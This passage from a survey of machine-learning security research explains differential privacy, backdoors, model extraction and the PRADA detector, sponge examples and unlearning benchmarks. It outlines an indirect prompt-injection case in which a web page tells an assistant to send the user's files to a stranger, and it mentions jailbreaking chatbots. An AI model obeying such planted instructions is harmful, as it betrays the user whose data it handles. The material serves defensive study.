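Pr[A(T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(T′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the error rate above, and smaller values mean stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails.

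Suppose a clinic trains a model without a patient's record, and there is a 10% chance that the model leads an insurer to raise her premium. With ε = 0.1, including her record can increase that chance to at most 10% × e^0.1, or about 11.05%, plus δ. Taking part therefore adds little to her risk, whatever else the insurer knows about her.

This protection requires randomness, which reduces accuracy. In randomised response, one of the methods in the SoK, people answer a question truthfully with probability q and otherwise at random. For a yes/no question, someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability (1 + q)/2, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability (1 − q)/2. Reducing the ratio of these two probabilities to e^0.1 requires a q of about 5%, so about 95% of the answers are random. The method is useful only with a very large number of people, such as the users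 of a web browser.

For neural networks, the usual method adds noise to the gradients during training. The amount needed depends on how much one record can change the model. Only loose bounds on this are known, so developers have to add a lot of noise. In practice, many choose a weak guarantee instead. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census, which used ε = 19.61. At that value, e^ε is about 330 million, so the formula alone gives almost no guarantee. They recommend also attacking the system to measure the actual leakage.

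### Sensitivity to data

Papernot and colleagues conclude that security and privacy both depend on a model's sensitivity to data. Privacy requires that the trained model change little when one training record changes, and security requires control over how the model's output responds to changes in its input. The paper distinguishes these two kinds of sensitivity but does not prove a connection between them.

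There is some evidence that making a model less sensitive to its data also makes it more secure. If a single record can hardly change a model, a few poisoned records can't change it much either, and NIST's taxonomy lists differential privacy as a possible defence against poisoning. This protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. With ε = 0.1 and ignoring δ, ten poisoned records can multiply the probability of a bad result by up to e, about 2.7, and a hundred can multiply it by up to e^10, about 22,000. Gradient masking shows that low sensitivity to inputs right around the training data is not enough for security. The conclusion that lower sensitivity improves security is therefore best read as a direction for research.

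### The argument dropped from the preprint

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in 2016 under the title *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. The preprint's abstract ends with the "(possibly unavoidable) tensions" between a model's complexity, accuracy and resilience to attack, whereas the published abstract ends with the need for a theory of sensitivity. The two versions are easy to confuse because Singapore Management University's repository lists the 2018 conference paper under the preprint's title and abstract.

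The preprint supported its claim with two theorems, which the published version leaves out. The first concerns a fixed family of models, such as all linear classifiers. Let L be the lowest error that any of them achieves on normal data. The preprint calls an attack α-effective if even the model best suited to the attacked data has an error of L + α on it. If such an attack occurs with probability q, every model in the family has an expected error of at least

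(1 − q)L + q(L + α) = L + qα.

With L = 2%, α = 10% and q = 20%, that is 4%. The result is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition, which already assumes that no model in the family can cope with the attack. The paper leaves open when such attacks exist.

The second theorem is that a richer family of models can reduce this error by some amount β. Its proof has a gap because it assumes that the model that does best on attacked data is also the best on normal data. A classifier that is best at reading signs with stickers may be mediocre on clean ones. The proof would work if a single model were best on both. This is plausible when an attack changes the inputs without changing their correct labels, but the preprint does not state or prove it.

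The tension between accuracy and resilience is probably real, at least in practice. The preprint acknowledges that a perfect classifier could not be fooled, so the two do not conflict in principle. They conflict because data is limited, and a more complex model needs more examples to learn well. Vassilev and colleagues provide better support for the claim than the two theorems do. They report that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs, and they call the trade-off inherent.

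### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the first such attack, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they chose. The trained model then assigned that class to any image with the patch.

The SoK never mentions backdoors by name. Its closest example is a spammer who puts the same keyword in many of the spam messages used for training and later sends spam without it. A backdoor fits the scheme as an attack on integrity, but it involves both training and inference, since the attacker tampers with training data and later supplies an input with the trigger. The SoK covers attacks on the two stages separately, so it has no natural place for an attack that combines them.

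Kearns and Li's limit doesn't help much with backdoors either, because it concerns the overall error rate, and a model with a backdoor can be accurate on every normal input. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) makes the same point about attacks on specific test inputs, which classic work on poisoning did not consider.

Later backdoors are harder to find. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (EuroS&P 2022), Salem and colleagues presented a method called the Backdoor Generating Network. As Vassilev and colleagues describe it, the trigger's location varies between poisoned examples, so the model learns to respond to it wherever it appears. This is a problem for defences that try to reconstruct the trigger, because they generally assume it stays in one place.

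### Instructions hidden in text

An attacker can hide instructions for a language model in the text it reads. For example, a web page that an assistant reads for a user might contain an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. It is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, with nothing that reliably separates them.

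Much of the SoK's scheme still applies. The attacker is an outsider who influences the input before the system collects it, like someone putting a sticker on a road sign, and needs no knowledge of the model. The four properties are less helpful, because a single hidden instruction can violate any of them, depending on its content. The SoK also deals mainly with the privacy of training data, but the files stolen in this example were never used for training.

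NIST's taxonomy differs from the SoK in several ways, some of them only in terminology:

| | SoK (2018) | NIST (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the model | Confidentiality | Part of privacy |
| Attacker who knows only the model's design | White-box | Gray-box |
| Backdoors | Not named | A separate class that usually needs control of both training and test data |
| Control of documents that a model reads | Part of the general input pipeline | A separate capability, "resource control" |
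| Users who get around a model's restrictions | Not covered | A separate goal, "misuse enablement" |

Misuse is the largest addition. When a user tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, they get the output they wanted and no other user is affected. NIST makes misuse a separate goal because the attacker is trying to defeat the owner's restrictions on the system's use, although it could also be called a failure of integrity, since the attacker chooses the output.

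## Model theft, energy attacks and the removal of training data

Some EuroS&P papers cover problems that can arise even when a model's labels are correct. An attacker may copy the model or make it waste time and energy, and its owner may be unable to remove a person's data from it after training.

### Model extraction

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The copy saves the thief the cost of training a model or paying for each prediction, and it can serve as a surrogate for building adversarial examples. Juuti and colleagues describe the usual procedure for a neural network:

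1. Collect a few real inputs for each class, such as ten photographs of every type of road sign.
2. Send them to the service and record its answers.
3. Train a surrogate on these inputs and answers.
4. Create synthetic inputs by altering the existing ones, usually with the help of the surrogate's slopes, so that they move towards the boundaries between classes.
5. Send the synthetic inputs to the service, add its answers to the collection and retrain the surrogate.
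6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the query budget runs out.

Inputs near a boundary are useful because they show where one class ends and the next begins. If the attacker adds an altered copy of every input in each round, the collection doubles each time, so 100 images become 102,400 after ten rounds.

Digital watermarking researchers had long faced a similar problem. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies the owner of an image or recording, and a detector checks whether the pattern is there. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) pointed out in *Forgotten Siblings* that this detector is in effect a classifier with two classes. Removing a watermark by trial and error corresponds to building an adversarial example, and reconstructing the hidden pattern corresponds to model extraction.

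To demonstrate the link, Quiring and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the detector of a watermarking scheme called Broken Arrows, using 40,000 images, half of them watermarked. They then used this surrogate to alter 250 watermarked images, and the real detector no longer found the watermark in any of them. They also adapted a defence from watermarking. Some watermark detectors look for suspicious series of queries, such as many inputs close to the decision boundary, and the researchers used the same idea to hinder the theft of decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a chain of tests.

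### A stronger extraction attack

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues presented in 2019, also monitors series of queries, but it works for neural networks. To test it, they first built a better attack. An earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues used fixed training settings and moved each image one step away from its current class. Juuti and colleagues used their real images to search for the best training settings, and moved each image in several small steps towards a randomly chosen class, which keeps the synthetic images from clustering together. They also tried shifting colours or brightness at random.

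The attacks targeted digit classifiers trained on MNIST and a classifier trained on GTSRB, which contains 43 classes of German road sign photographs. The attacker had ten real images per class and made a little over 100,000 queries. In the table, "agreement" measures how well the surrogate's answers match the original's on test images. "Forced labels" is the share of adversarial examples, built on the surrogate to get a chosen label, that the original also gave that label. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues, designed for much smaller models, uses no real images.

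| Attack | Digits: agreement | Digits: forced labels | Signs: agreement | Signs: forced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | 6.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Papernot and colleagues | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Juuti and colleagues, random classes | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Juuti and colleagues, random colours | – | – | 62.5% | 27.5% |

A surrogate model that agrees poorly with the original can still be good at fooling it. With random classes, the road sign surrogate had an agreement below one half, yet about 85% of its adversarial examples worked. Random brightness changes did poorly on digits. In a separate test, they lowered agreement by about 7 percentage points and the rate of forced labels by about 22 points, compared with moving each image one step away from its class.

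Returning only the label, without the probabilities, is a weak defence. In tests with real images alone, it lowered agreement by at most three percentage points, although it made adversarial examples transfer less often. Real images help the attacker most. With 50 per digit, the attacker reached 93% agreement without any synthetic queries.

### Detecting theft from the spread of queries

For each new query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same client that received the same label. For ordinary clients, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. An attacker's synthetic images lie a fixed step away from older ones, so the same few distances recur.

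Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that are over three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ a_i x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)².

Here x_(i) are the distances in ascending order, x̄ is their mean, and a_i are fixed weights derived from the normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed, and PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ.

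For example, with five distances, the weighted sum is 0.665 times the gap between the largest and the smallest, plus 0.241 times the gap between the second largest and the second smallest. A harmless client with distances of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 has a sum of 0.665 × 4 + 0.241 × 2 = 3.14, so W = 3.14² / 10 = 0.99. An attacker with distances of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 10 has a sum of 0.665 × 7 = 4.66, so W = 4.66² / 39.2 = 0.55. With a threshold of 0.96, only the attacker triggers the alarm.

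Juuti and colleagues measured false alarms with 30 simulated clients, each sending 6,000 harmless images. The images came from the same collections as the training data, from similar collections and from random noise. They also simulated a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The false alarm rate column shows the share of blocks of 50 harmless queries that raised at least one alarm. The other columns show the number of queries before detection.

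| Model and threshold | False alarms | Tramèr and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues | Random classes | Random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1% without the approaching car | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

PRADA therefore caught both earlier attacks without a false alarm, as the paper's abstract claims. The new attack on road signs is harder to detect because its large steps happen to produce distances like those between ordinary photographs. Catching it requires a threshold of 0.94, at which the approaching car sets off many false alarms.

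Detection also comes late for a simple model. With digits, the alarm goes off soon after the attacker switches from real to synthetic images, but by then a surrogate trained on only the 100 real images already agrees with the original model 83% of the time. For road signs, agreement at that stage is 32%. After an alarm, the owner can block the client or return the second or third most likely label to make the copy less accurate.

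An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Hiding 1,600 queries of Papernot and colleagues' attack on the digit model would take at least 14,274 dummies. Across all the attacks, each useful query needs about three to ten dummies. Suitable dummy images are also hard to make, and adding random noise to real images did not work.

Splitting the queries over many accounts is easier, because PRADA examines each client separately. An attacker with thousands of real photographs may not need synthetic images and would look much like the harmless clients in the test. Juuti and colleagues assumed an attacker with only a few real images, so their detection rates don't cover this case.

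PRADA doesn't carry over directly to chatbots. It compares queries that received the same label, and a chatbot answers in free text.

### Sponge examples

A sponge example is an input designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. Shumailov and colleagues presented the attack at EuroS&P in 2021 and described two reasons inputs of the same size can take different amounts of time or energy to process.

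The amount of computation a language model needs depends partly on the number of tokens, the pieces into which it splits text. Common words are usually a single token, while the model breaks rare or misspelt words into fragments. "Athazagoraphobia", the fear of being forgotten, has 16 letters and becomes four tokens: "ath", "az", "agor" and "aphobia". With one typing error, "Athazagoraphpbia" becomes seven: "ath", "az", "agor", "aph", "p", "bi" and "a". The string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" also has 16 characters but becomes 16 tokens. A translation model also produces its output one token at a time, and each step depends on all the input tokens and all the output so far. An input that leads to a very long translation therefore requires especially large amounts of computation.

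The other difference is the number of zeros inside the network. Many networks use an activation function that turns every negative value into zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros lets these chips skip fewer multiplications, so they use more energy.

Shumailov and colleagues searched for sponge examples with a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random inputs, measures the energy use or response time for each and keeps the highest 10%. It then joins the left part of one text to the right part of another, changes some words at random and repeats. A white-box attacker can estimate energy use from the model's internals, while a black-box attacker only needs to measure response time or energy use. For images, they also used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses the network's gradients to find inputs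 that produce larger activations.

The table gives the cost on a graphics processor relative to ordinary text, for the longest inputs tested on each task.

| Task | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
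| English to German (2018 model) | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English to Russian | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

The abstract on Shumailov and colleagues' preprint page gives a 10- to 200-fold rise in energy use, but the main results in the 2021 version show a rise of at most about 43-fold, and some tasks barely slow down. The effect is also weaker when the attacker has no access to the target model. Sponge examples made for one translation model raised the energy use of other translation models by a factor of about 1.6 to 3.3.

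The largest slowdown was on a live service, Microsoft's Azure translator. The researchers evolved a pool of 500 texts of 50 characters each over 50 rounds, guided only by response time. In four separate runs, the slowest responses took up to 6 seconds, or 6,000 times the average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

The computation may have increased by less than a factor of 6,000. The researchers suspected that Azure stored earlier answers, which could explain part of the very low average response time, since their own graphics processor needed about 50 milliseconds for an ordinary sentence. A 6-second wait for 50 characters is still a serious delay, and the researchers reported the problem to Microsoft before publication.

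Image models were much less vulnerable. In a simulation of a chip that skips zeros, sponge images used only 1–3% more energy than natural images. An image classifier normally resizes every picture to the same dimensions and runs the same steps, so an attacker can raise energy use only by reducing the number of zeros. In one standard network, natural images already left about 87% of the values non-zero, and the best sponge images raised this to 90%.

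### Limits on cost and later attacks

Shumailov and colleagues proposed that, before releasing a model, its owners measure the energy or time that normal inputs take and set a cut-off. The system would stop any request that exceeds the cut-off and return an error. Limiting the number of requests per user is not enough, because a sponge example increases the energy or time each request takes.

The researchers did not measure how many honest requests such a cut-off would stop. Text full of rare names or typos also splits into many tokens, so some honest users would have their requests stopped. A looser limit would affect fewer of them, but a limit of three times the usual energy, for example, would still let an attacker triple the energy used by every request. In a self-driving car, stopping a slow computation may be dangerous, and the researchers recommended designing such systems for the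 worst case, with a fallback such as slowing to a stop.

Later attacks no longer need a special input for each request. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) tampered with training so that the finished model uses more energy on every input. The attacker only needs to control a few model updates, for instance as one participant in federated learning. The attack can cancel almost all the savings from specialised chips. SkipSponge, an attack described in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), has a similar effect but alters the weights of a finished model. The 2026 paper's own attack targets spiking networks, whose neurons save energy by sending only occasional pulses.

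For image models, later research mainly made the attack faster to prepare. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) presents methods for finding images that leave as few zero activations as the earlier sponge images, or fewer, in a fraction of the search time. One method runs a large set of natural photographs through the network and picks the 100 that take the most energy to process. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, covers attacks on object detectors and on networks that adjust how much they compute to the input, where attackers can exploit more than the number of zeros.

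Language models that reason at length before answering are vulnerable to energy attacks in principle, because they also generate text one token at a time. An input that prolongs the reasoning increases energy use even if the final answer is short.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model. A person may ask a company to delete their data under the right to be forgotten, or the company may discover that some of its records were wrong. The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without those records, but this takes a lot of computation for large models. Approximate methods alter the existing model and cannot guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

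Researchers therefore test the result with membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. In a simple test, a researcher trains a small classifier to distinguish the removed images from images the model never saw, using the model's errors on each. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

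*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), the unlearning benchmark on the 2025 EuroS&P programme, compared 18 approximate methods. Three are classic baselines, seven did well in a 2023 competition and eight come from other research papers. The benchmark uses five image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and UTKFace (faces sorted by age). It pairs each dataset with two network designs, except UTKFace, which has only one, for a total of nine combinations. In each combination, the methods had to remove a random 10% of the training images from ten separately trained models.

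Cadet and colleagues used a model retrained without the removed images as the standard. Their main measure of accuracy, the retention deviation, is

|r_kept − 1| + |r_removed − 1| + |r_test − 1|,

where each r is the unlearned model's accuracy on a set of images divided by the retrained model's accuracy on the same set. Zero is a perfect score. Before any unlearning, one CIFAR-100 model had ratios of 0.98, 1.81 and 1.02, for a deviation of 0.02 + 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.85. Most of this came from the images due for removal, of which it classified 98% correctly, compared with 55% for the retrained model.

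Their privacy measure, indiscernibility, is 1 − |2m − 1|, where m is the accuracy of the membership test. The same CIFAR-100 model had m = 0.73, which gives a score of about 0.54. A perfect score of 1 means the test does no better than guessing.

Cadet and colleagues sorted the methods into three groups for each combination. The table shows how often some of the methods reached the top group and their average speed on one of the network designs.

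| Method | How it works | Top group, accuracy | Top group, privacy | Speed compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked Small Gradients | Resets the weights with the smallest combined gradients, then trains on the kept images | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 5.3× |
| Convolution Transpose | Swaps rows and columns in the image filters, then trains on the kept images | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 10.6× |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on the kept images only | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5.7× |
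| Negative Gradient Plus | Raises the error on removed images and lowers it on kept ones | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 7.6× |
| Gradient ascent | Only raises the error on removed images | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | about 100× (four datasets) |

Gradient ascent is a common baseline in research papers, so beating it proves little. Fisher Forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, did not produce a full set of usable models in any of the nine combinations.

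Masked Small Gradients ranks first because it is consistent, but for every combination, some other method was at least as good on both measures. On CIFAR-100 with one of the networks, it classified 38% of the test images correctly, compared with 53% for Convolution Transpose and 55% for the retrained model.

### Why a membership test is not proof of removal

A model that passes one membership test may still reveal traces of the data under a better attack. The simple test applies the same rule to every image, while a stronger one, U-LiRA, compares the unlearned model's output for each image with the outputs of models that never saw that image. Cadet and colleagues ran U-LiRA only on CIFAR-10, producing 640 unlearned models per method. Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose resisted the attack well, but the researchers warned that approximate methods are only as strong as the attacks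 used to test them.

The simple test also makes systematic mistakes. Cadet and colleagues applied it to retrained CIFAR-100 models that had not been trained on the removed images, and it flagged the same 10% of those images as training data in all ten runs. If each result were an independent coin toss, the test would flag only about 0.1% of the images (1 in 1,024) every time. The result probably depends on how easy an image is to classify, since an easy image produces a small error whether or not the model was trained on it. The test could also miss a difficult training image because its error is large.

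Comparing the weights of the unlearned and retrained models was also inconclusive. No unlearning method consistently produced weights close to the retrained ones, and models at similar distances from the retrained weights performed very differently. Differential privacy can provide a mathematical guarantee, but it has to be part of the original training, so it does not help with most models already in use.

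The benchmark covers a single removal of randomly chosen images. A real service would receive many small requests over time, perhaps for unusual images that the model has memorised, and the rankings may not hold under those conditions. Results also varied between training runs with identical settings, so testing only one model can be misleading. *SUPREME* (2026) offers a common framework for reproducible tests of image unlearning.
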